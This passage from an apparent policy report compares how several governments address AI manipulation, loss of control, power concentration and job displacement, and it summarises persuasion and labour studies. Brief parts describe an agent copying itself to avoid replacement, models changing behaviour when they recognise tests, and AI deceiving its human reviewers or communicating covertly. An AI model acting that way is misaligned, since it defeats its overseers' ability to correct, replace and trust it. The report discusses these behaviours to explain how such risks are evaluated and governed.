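Concentration of power fits the definition better. Exclusive access to the strongest model could be a source of power, and the code treats harm that is hard to reverse as a sign of systemic risk. But a provider would have to assess the danger of its own success. It could test whether its model can write malicious software, but no comparable test would show whether the company had become too powerful. This is a reason to give the assessment to someone else rather than leave it optional.

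### What Article 5 prohibits

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. Its conditions are cumulative, as the German regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, so a practice that fails to meet any one of them is outside the ban. In outline:

1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
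3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. A person consequently makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines, as summarised by Privacy World (2025), say that subliminal techniques include images and sounds that people do not consciously notice. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means.

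In a hypothetical case that illustrates the conditions, two lenders use chatbots to sell the same expensive loan to a customer who is behind on her rent.

| Condition | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited technique | Yes: the chatbot falsely claims that other lenders have rejected her and that the offer ends in 20 minutes | No: the chatbot identifies itself as the lender's AI and argues for the loan with accurate figures |
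| Impaired decision | Yes: she believes that she has no alternative | No: she knows the total cost and has time to compare offers |
| Different decision | Yes: she would have taken a cheaper loan | Perhaps: she might not have borrowed without the chatbot's arguments |
| Significant harm | Yes: she cannot keep up the payments and loses her savings | Possibly: she may also struggle to repay |
| Banned? | Yes | No |

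Lender B's chatbot may be just as persuasive and leave the customer just as poor, but it is legal under this ban because it uses no prohibited technique and she can still make an informed decision.

The harm condition excludes manipulation that causes only minor harm. For example, a chatbot that used a false deadline to make someone renew a subscription for €8 would deceive the customer but hardly cause significant harm. Consumer law might apply instead.

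Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar conditions on distortion and harm. This ban does not require deception, so Lender B would have to be careful if its chatbot singled out people in financial distress. The list does not include loneliness, so a lonely adult without a disability or money problems is harder to protect. China's rules on companion services address that situation more directly.

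A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, also apply to the bans. A security service that used AI to manipulate people could therefore be exempt from the Act altogether.

### AI against expert persuaders

Two large experiments in 2026 tested the kinds of influence that these rules treat differently. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied strong persuasion in conversations about a single subject. Britain's AI Security Institute funded the research and employs several of the researchers.

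In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups.

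| Human persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points.

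The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants largely could not tell when their partner was saying something false.

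In the fourth study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinions did not last. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were also paid to spend time on a political conversation, which most people never do with a chatbot.

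### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

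One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true shift could be zero.

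Part of the reason is that people rarely discussed topics that let the chatbot bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. When the chatbot did mention basic income, the relevant passages had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More exposure did not obviously make people easier to persuade, since participants whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had over twice as many conversations with persuasive content as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

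The comparison somewhat favours open persuasion. The researchers measured its effect right after the conversation, while a covert argument might have been weeks old when they measured its effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects fade. But timing probably explains only part of the difference. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, less than a third of the open one.

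Participants in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A determined company might still persuade users more effectively than the researchers, who gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. But Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

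### Do the rules cover open persuasion?

Article 5 almost certainly does not cover strong, open persuasion that uses accurate information. PPC Land cites the legal researcher Théo Antunes, who distinguishes persuasion by logical reasoning from manipulation, deception and other kinds of influence. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets the ban as meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. If someone knows that a chatbot is arguing for a policy, considers its arguments and changes their mind, they have made an autonomous decision, however large the change.

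The ban would probably miss the covert chatbot as well. Its hidden instructions might count as a manipulative technique, but a small shift in opinion on basic income is not a decision that causes significant harm. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mainly mention harm to people's health and finances. Political manipulation does not fit these categories well, even if a 1-point shift could decide a close election.

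On this evidence, Article 5 targets the weaker method and permits the stronger one. That is defensible if the purpose is to protect people's autonomy, but the ban therefore offers little protection against a company or government that uses openly persuasive AI to change public opinion.

False claims make this harder to judge. Suppose a campaign tells its chatbot to use as many facts as possible, and the chatbot invents a third of them. The chatbot is open about its aim, but many listeners will believe false claims. It is unclear whether this technique is "purposefully" deceptive if nobody asked for false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI. The Act separately requires providers to make clear to users when they are, but earlier research they cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

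The code of practice is broader: its definition of harmful manipulation includes persuasion as a means and does not require that people be unaware of it, though their unawareness makes the risk more serious. The code also lists the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as a source of systemic risk. A provider therefore has good reason to test how persuasive its model is, even if the model persuades openly and accurately.

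Whether the result counts as a risk depends on the meaning of "distortion". A provider could argue that accurate arguments never distort beliefs. On a stricter reading, 37 claims in 14 minutes impair people's judgement because most people cannot check that many. The code does not settle this, and each company makes the initial judgement about its own model.

The covert campaign fits the code's definition more easily because it targets a large population without their knowledge. Providers must include their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) in their report to the AI Office, so officials could discover instructions for such a campaign if the company reported them honestly. They would not find instructions that another company had added to its own product. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could instead look for changes in how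 chatbots answer the same questions.

Both experiments could help providers define the tiers that the code requires. "More persuasive than expert humans" is a measurable capability, but the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, had on average reached it by May 2026, so a provider would need at least one higher tier. A provider should also measure how often persuasive messages reach users, because even a very persuasive model has little influence on people who never discuss politics with it. If the risk were too high, shorter and slower answers on political subjects would be an obvious safeguard, though they might also leave users less well informed.

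## South Korea, Singapore, India and the Nordic states

South Korea followed the European Union in passing a law that sets safety duties for the largest AI models. India decided it did not need such a law yet, and Singapore hosted the drafting of an international research agenda. Finland applies the EU's AI Act as a member state, and Norway has been preparing to adopt it. None of the five countries leads frontier AI development, so their officials write mostly about systems that foreign companies build.

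### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that the law covers only "high-impact" AI, the safety of "high-performance" AI, and transparency about generative AI.

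The Act defines high-impact AI by its use, much as the EU defines high-risk systems. These uses include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, transport, hiring and loans. A company in one of these fields needs a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, and records of its safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026).

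To count as high-performance AI in South Korea, a system must have used a total of at least 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to trigger the EU's duties but not South Korea's. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* wrongly describes the threshold as a speed, in operations per second, but correctly notes that a system can fall into both categories and be subject to both sets of duties.

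Developers above the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report how they do so. These duties are less specific than the EU's. The European code of practice names four risks that every provider must assess, but Cooley's account of the Korean duties lists none. A developer could apparently submit a plan about data leaks and service failures without testing whether its model resists being shut down.

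Korean officials called the safety duties a world first, which is accurate only among individual countries, because the EU's had applied since August 2025. The South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines, which rules them out until late January 2027. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* notes that the Act does not apply to defence and national security.

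### Loss of control at the Korean institute

Loss of control appears more clearly in descriptions of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would research risks such as abuse and loss of control. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* gives three examples of loss of control from the launch: AI that replicates itself, AI weapon systems, and superintelligence. AI weapon systems are a doubtful example, because a weapon that does exactly what its commander wants is dangerous but under control.

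The legal basis is more general. Article 12 of the Act, which Korea AISI (2025) quotes in slides, refers to protecting people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI. Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* does not mention loss of control, although the first task it lists is classifying national risks. The institute's interest in loss of control therefore seems to depend more on its leaders' priorities than on an explicit legal duty. According to IST, an American think tank, the institute has since worked on an AI Risk Map that sorts risks by cause, stage and actor, partly in response to concern about "diminishing human control".

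Kim Myuhng-joo, the institute's first head, described it as an organisation that supports Korean companies rather than a regulator. If its researchers found that a model could escape its operators, they could advise the ministry and the developer but would have no power to act themselves.

Job displacement is an unusually clear part of the institute's mission, which includes assessing in advance how AI will affect employment and helping to develop a response. The law's reference to employment concerns the use of AI to evaluate applicants, not job displacement. The transparency rules have the same limits in addressing manipulation as the labels in Biden's order. Concentration of power is not named as a risk. The closest measure requires foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives officials someone to contact but does not reduce the companies' power.

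### Singapore's strategy and the Singapore Consensus

Singapore committed 1.5 billion Singapore dollars (about €1 billion) to AI when it updated its national strategy in 2023, according to the Finnish government's comparison of how six countries coordinate AI policy (Valtioneuvosto, 2025). About a third was for computing infrastructure and skills, and the rest was for promoting AI more broadly. Singapore's Chief AI Officer reports directly to a minister and coordinates a team of 40.

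*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does not commit Singapore's government to anything. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it after a meeting in Singapore in May. Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of its three lead writers, call it "not a policy document" and exclude policy research from its scope. Staff of Singapore's media and technology regulator helped to organise it, and contributors included officials from South Korea's institute, India's IT ministry and the EU's AI Office. All of them took part as individuals, so their participation does not show their governments' views.

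The Consensus defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This is narrower than the EU code's definition, which does not require the loss to be lasting. An agent that escaped for a week before engineers deleted it might meet the EU's definition but probably not the Consensus's.

To assess the risk, researchers need to measure a system's capability and propensity separately. Capability is whether the system can plan and act alone, evade oversight, persuade people, obtain money and computing power, carry out cyberattacks or do AI research. Propensity is how often it uses these abilities to undermine control, and why.

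Suppose testers tell an agent to copy itself to another server, and it succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts. They then give it ordinary office work and let it discover that a newer model will replace it, and it tries to copy itself in 2 of 100 runs. The first result shows that the agent can copy itself, and the second that it sometimes tries to without being asked. The probability of losing control would also depend on whether the company noticed the copy and could delete it, so neither figure measures that probability.

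The figures would also apply only to the tested conditions. Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to report the model, the software around it, the environment, the task and the budget, since a different setup can produce a different result. Some models also recognise tests and change their behaviour. If the agent in the example guessed that the office was artificial, the figure of 2 in 100 might be far too low.

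Tests like these do not cover every way of losing control. People may deliberately release highly autonomous agents, some of which already earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. Casper and Mindermann report fears that such agents could spread through the internet like an invasive species. The tests would also miss the gradual loss of control that British officials described, which the Consensus also covers.

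The Consensus calls assessing loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It considers current AI abilities insufficient for a full loss of control, but says evidence for the component abilities is growing. Its priorities include clear red lines and ways for outside authorities to learn about powerful systems that companies use only internally. A government would still have to decide what happens when a system crosses a red line.

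The Consensus mentions jobs and market concentration only as subjects for studies of AI's effects on society, alongside inequality and polarisation. It gives persuasion more attention because an AI system could use it to escape control. It defines AGI as AI that can do "most cognitive work as well as humans".

### India's six categories of risk

India's IT ministry appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft a national approach to AI. The resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Government of India, 2025), published in November, divide the risks into six categories.

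| Category | Examples in the guidelines | Nearest of the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, attacks on infrastructure | Manipulation, in part |
| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data in a decision about someone's employment | None |
| Transparency failures | Use of personal data without consent | None |
| Systemic risks | Disruption from market concentration, geopolitical instability or new regulation | Concentration of power |
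| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | Loss of control |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons | Manipulation, in part |

The Indian committee used "systemic risk" to mean the risk of interruptions to the AI supply chain, such as a foreign supplier cutting off access, whereas in EU law it means the risk of harm from the most capable models.

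The list of risks also varies between official texts. The guidelines' overview omits loss of control, as does a government release from December, in which the Press Information Bureau (2025) mentions bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency. The Press Information Bureau's February summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), includes loss of control. Anyone who relied on the December release would wrongly conclude that India had not considered the risk.

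The committee says people might lose control because AI systems can change in ways that are hard to predict, and groups of them might develop covert ways of communicating. It recommends that people review important decisions before AI carries them out. For high-speed financial trading, where nobody could react in time, it suggests circuit breakers and automated checks instead. These measures suit systems that malfunction but offer less protection against a model that deceives its reviewers, who would see only what the model presented and might approve it.

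### Why India relies on existing law

The Indian committee argued that existing laws cover many of AI's harms. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfakes that impersonate people, and the data protection law applies to the use of personal data without consent. Banks and other industries have their own regulators, who know their fields and can enforce the rules. India therefore prefers to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself.

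The committee also wanted to avoid burdening a young industry. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee believed that voluntary measures could provide evidence for binding rules later. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines*.

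The committee did find gaps in existing law. The law on prenatal testing, for example, may not adequately cover AI that could reveal a foetus's sex from medical images and so enable illegal sex selection. The Information Technology Act, more than two decades old, does not make clear who is liable when an AI system generates its own material. The committee proposed amendments and a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties.

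The argument from existing law is strongest for fraud, impersonation and misuse of data, where a person or company has broken an existing law. It is much weaker for loss of control. If a model copied itself to a foreign server against its developer's wishes, a court might hold the developer liable for the damage, but the ruling would come too late to stop the model. Waiting for evidence of harm also works badly when the first serious case could be irreversible.

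India has acted most firmly on manipulation through synthetic media. Its rules require platforms to label AI-generated material and attach permanent information about its origin. Large social networks must also check what users declare about their posts. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection from liability for users' content, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. The guidelines also warn that recommendation systems exploit children's "developing brains" to keep their attention, but the committee mainly encourages technical solutions.

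India's six categories do not include job displacement. The committee expected AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and its training programmes aim mostly to spread AI skills. Concentration of power is more prominent. In the foreword, Krishnan warns that computing power, data and models are in the hands of "a few global players". The government is responding by increasing supply. It offers start-ups and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 AI chips, and it has supported four start-ups building Indian models. This may make India less dependent on foreign companies, but it does not restrain those companies or prevent an Indian company from becoming dominant.

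### Finland: a mention of AGI and few staff

Finland followed its 2017 strategy with a second AI programme that ended in 2023. The Digital Compass, a broader plan that runs to 2030, now covers AI, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The government intended to give AI a larger role in the plan's 2026 update.

Valtioneuvosto's memo comparing Singapore with other countries also lists the development of the concept of AGI among the changes that affect several ministries. Several Finnish agencies already study future technologies, and the memo suggests connecting their work, including their work on AGI's effects on society, to policy and regulation earlier. It does not describe what those effects might be.

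In the memo, the ministries for employment, education and social affairs share responsibility for the future of work. The justice ministry deals with automated decisions and democracy, and the interior ministry with AI's effect on crime. The memo does not explicitly assign loss of control or concentration of power to any ministry. But Finnish companies and regulators must follow EU rules on manipulation and loss of control, so the absence of national measures matters less than it would in India.

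Finland's main constraint is staff. The only additional resources for coordinating AI policy were a temporary project with the equivalent of two full-time employees, due to end in October 2026. According to the memo, the existing structure is basically sound, but a single national adviser could achieve only a limited amount. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that tests of persuasion and self-replication also help to detect misuse, so a small team can use them to work on both loss of control and misuse.

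### Norway: from ethics to extreme scenarios

Norway's first AI strategy, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dealt mainly with using AI responsibly. In its foreword, the digitalisation minister recommended transparency, explainability and cautious testing, and noted that employers and unions expected AI to affect the labour market. In *The Digital Norway of the Future*, the government's digitalisation strategy for 2024 to 2030, the concern was a shortage of workers. Its foreword calls for a larger workforce because the population is ageing, and does not mention people losing their jobs to AI.

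Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre addressed the risk of losing control of AI in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, the government would have intervened, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). His own response was limited to contacting other leaders and preparing to discuss AI at the United Nations.

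In October, Norway's government was working on a strategy for AI safety (Urke, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, 2026). On 13 November it appointed an expert group to assess how AI affects the country's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). The scenarios range from biological weapons to technology that is completely out of control (Jørgenrud, *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*, 2026). The group has eight members under Olav Lysne, a computer scientist, and must report by 1 March 2027 (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). The government also plans a new national AI strategy. Sweden adopted its own in February 2026 and aims to rank among the world's top ten AI countries (Swedish Ministry of Finance, *Sweden’s AI Strategy in five minutes*, 2026).

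Norwegian ministers describe concentration of power as dependence. In a June speech, *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, research minister Aasland (2026) said that Europe had in practice ceded the development of essential technologies to the United States and China. A task force is identifying Norway's critical dependencies, and the state is funding research centres and Norwegian language models. Aasland also mentioned risks to how people think and learn, which is close to manipulation but could equally mean students relying on AI for homework. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation will give more specific protection once Norway has adopted it. The Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* set late summer 2026 as the target for the Norwegian version of the Act.

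### Do dependence and weak leverage explain the differences?

Dependence on foreign systems explains quite well how India and Norway write about concentration of power. Both worry that other countries hold the essential technology, and both respond by building up their own. The explanation fits South Korea less well, since its law and institute emphasise the competitiveness of Korean companies. Dependence also doesn't explain which governments mention loss of control. India lists it as a risk but Finland's memo omits it, although both countries rely on frontier models from abroad.

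India regulates the use of AI and leaves its development to others. This looks more like a choice than a necessity arising from limited power over developers. India's committee justified the approach by citing existing laws, the benefits of innovation and a lack of evidence of harm. South Korea imposes duties on foreign developers as a condition of doing business there, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, advises American companies to check whether they comply before they launch a product. India has a far larger population and could presumably try the same.

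Støre's comparison with arms companies is better evidence of weak leverage, because Norway cannot easily intervene in an American laboratory. But Norway had no more power over foreign developers in 2020, when its strategy dealt mainly with ethics and responsible use. The differences since then were in AI itself and the warnings from people who build it. Timing may also explain part of the contrast with Finland, whose memo dates from September 2025, a year before Støre's remarks.

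## Job displacement: what governments forecast and what they do

Governments have more freedom to act alone on job displacement than on the other risks. Norway, for example, cannot make an American laboratory change its plans, but it can pay unemployment benefits, fund training and change its taxes. The right response depends on what governments expect to happen, and official documents often fail to distinguish between three claims: that AI will change people's tasks, that some people will lose their jobs, and that human labour will lose most of its economic value.

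### Changed tasks, lost jobs and cheap labour

A job consists of many tasks, and AI can take over some of them without ending the job. An accountant who no longer types invoices may spend the time advising clients. Most forecasts start with these tasks. *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, published in March 2024 by the British think tank IPPR, found that existing generative AI could affect 11% of tasks, rising to 59% if companies integrated it more deeply. These figures describe what AI could do, and employers may not use it for all of those tasks.

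Whether people then lose their jobs depends largely on demand. If AI doubles the output of each of an agency's ten translators and customers order the same amount as before, the agency needs only five translators. If it halves its prices and orders double, it can keep all ten. The same exposure figure fits both outcomes. IPPR's estimate of eight million lost jobs was the upper end of a range that also included large gains in wages and output.

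The claim that labour will lose most of its value goes much further. Displaced translators can normally move to other work, but not if AI can do that work too. An employer has little reason to pay someone £200 for a report that AI can write equally well for £5, so the price of AI caps the wage. People would still earn more where customers want a human or the law requires one, where the work is physical, or where computing power is too scarce to automate everything.

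Official wording ranges across all three claims. The White House's "task-level workforce realignment" refers to changed tasks, and the Action Plan's "job displacement" refers to lost jobs. The Chinese framework's statement that labour loses value as a factor of production comes closest to the most radical claim, but the framework does not specify how far the loss would go.

Economists' growth forecasts also differ depending on how much work they assume AI will automate. *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a literature review, contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate with one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Acemoglu expects companies to find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks within ten years, which would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the whole decade. Korinek and Suh model AGI that can do nearly everything people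 do, and in some of their scenarios the economy grows by 100% to 300% in a decade.

### Why output can rise while wages and tax revenue fall

Everything an economy produces becomes income for either workers or the owners of capital, such as machines, software and land. AI that replaces people shifts income from workers to owners. Total income can therefore grow while wages shrink.

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers get 60 and owners get 40. If AI raises output by 20% to 120 but reduces the workers' share to 45%, workers get 54, which is 10% less than before, and owners get 66.

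Tax revenue may rise or fall. If the government takes 35% of wages and 20% of capital income, revenue rises from 29 to 32.1 because capital income grows by 26. But if that additional income goes to foreign companies that pay no tax in the country, revenue falls to 26.9. Falling revenue is therefore a particular danger for countries that buy their AI from abroad, and it would come just as more people claimed benefits.

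Lower wages can also limit growth, as in the Transformation Economy scenario, unless the owners of capital spend enough of their gains in the same country.

The UK's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has begun to discuss how AI could affect tax receipts and labour's share of income (*Fiscal risks and sustainability*, 2026).

### What the employment data show

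The best-known evidence of harm concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of software developers of that age was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

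Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they compared workers within the same firm. They made this comparison because technology companies may have caused the gap by hiring too many people during the pandemic and then cutting back. Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of any shock that affects everyone there equally. But a shock such as higher interest rates may lead a firm to stop hiring juniors before it dismisses anyone, and the comparison cannot fully rule this out.

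In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and accountants, and linked the answers to official records. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but their earnings and recorded hours did not change measurably. The sample was large enough to rule out average effects of more than one or two percent.

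In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It changed only slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

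These findings can be reconciled. The Danish study follows people who already have jobs, so it would largely miss graduates who were never hired. People in their early twenties in exposed occupations are also too few to change a country's occupational mix much. On balance, the evidence suggests that any damage so far has been to entry-level hiring, with little effect on overall employment.

A decline in junior hiring would matter because junior staff learn by doing the simple work that AI now does. The literature review cites research by Catalini and colleagues on this "missing junior loop", in which companies that stop training beginners will later lack experts who can check the AI. The decline is somewhat surprising, because an experiment by Noy and Zhang found that AI raised the productivity of weaker writers most. But an employer may still prefer to give the tool to an experienced employee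 and leave the junior post empty.

All of these studies mainly measure the effects of AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by METR, an American evaluator, that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A small effect in 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the effect will be small in 2028. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* concluded in January 2026 that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions.

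### British measures: courses and an institute

The largest British measure is a skills target. According to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report one year after the plan, the government wants to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 and had delivered more than a million free courses with technology companies by January. Fewer people may have been trained, since one person can take several courses. The government has also committed £187 million to TechFirst, which provides technology training and scholarships, mainly for young people.

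A course in using AI helps an accountant whose tasks are changing. It does less for one whose employer no longer needs accountants.

In January 2026 the government also set up the AI and Future of Work Unit, whose tasks included advising departments on when to introduce new policies. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the unit would bring departments together behind "a plan of practical help and support", according to Civil Service World's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*.

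Five months later the unit became part of the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the technology department run jointly. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as "not a policy-setting body". Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, chairs it. The institute can use data from LinkedIn, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to share insights into how people use their systems. More than 30 large employers, including BT and EDF, will share data on AI in their workplaces, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

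The research programme covers most of what a government would need to know. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the institute's prospectus, describes studies of wages, movement between jobs, the division of income between labour and capital, and the public finances. The institute will also give departments regular indicators and dashboards. But the prospectus sets no level at which a falling indicator would require a minister to act. Departments remain responsible for policy, and no single department is responsible for preparing for mass unemployment.

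Spending on this research is modest. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry, alongside £165 million for biosecurity and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. In November an MP asked how the government was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), mentioned an extra £23 million for the Economics Institute, training for more than 400,000 young people, and new apprenticeships and AI work placements, but did not include any findings from the monitoring.

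### American and Chinese measures

The American Action Plan led to a similar research body. The US Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* describes a laboratory that combines public and private data on jobs, skills and productivity. Its 41 founding partners include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Walmart, as well as job sites and staffing agencies. The partners can provide up-to-date information that official surveys lack, such as last week's number of vacancies for junior programmers. But several of them sell the technology that may displace workers, so the department would need other data to check theirs.

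The US Department of Labor was also asked to pilot rapid retraining and new routes into entry-level work, and to help train people for occupations needed for AI infrastructure. An electrician who wires data centres may benefit from the AI boom even if office workers lose their jobs to AI. It is doubtful that the pilots could grow quickly in a crisis. CSET's *Promises and Progress* describes American workforce training as fragmented and short of public funding.

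In March 2026, the White House made workforce requests to Congress that may move faster than its more divisive requests because both parties favor them, according to EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*. Even if Congress adopted all the workforce requests, displaced workers would get no additional income.

China's government wants both fast AI adoption and protection for employment. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also told officials to support AI training, assess the employment risks of AI applications and steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs. The policy does not define an unacceptable employment risk, so local officials may find it easier to pursue the numerical adoption target.

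Chinese labour law offers individual workers some protection. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that switching to AI was the company's own business decision and not the kind of unforeseeable change in circumstances that can justify ending a contract. A rule like this makes employers negotiate with their workers, retrain them or pay compensation, but it does not help graduates who are never hired.

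| Government | Funded or promised | Only studied | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI courses, scholarships, apprenticeships, work placements | Jobs, wages, labour's share of income, public finances | None specific to AI |
| United States | Retraining pilots; AI skills in existing programmes, if Congress agrees | Jobs, skills, adoption and productivity | None specific to AI |
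| China | AI training and support for re-employment | Employment risks of AI applications | None in the AI Plus policy |

Spending on ordinary unemployment benefits rises automatically when more people are out of work, because more people claim them. The United States also has a formal trigger for extending these benefits. When unemployment in a state is high enough, people who have used up their regular benefits can usually claim for up to 13 more weeks, and in some states up to 20. Congress designed this scheme for recessions, in which most people eventually find similar work.

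### One million and five million displaced

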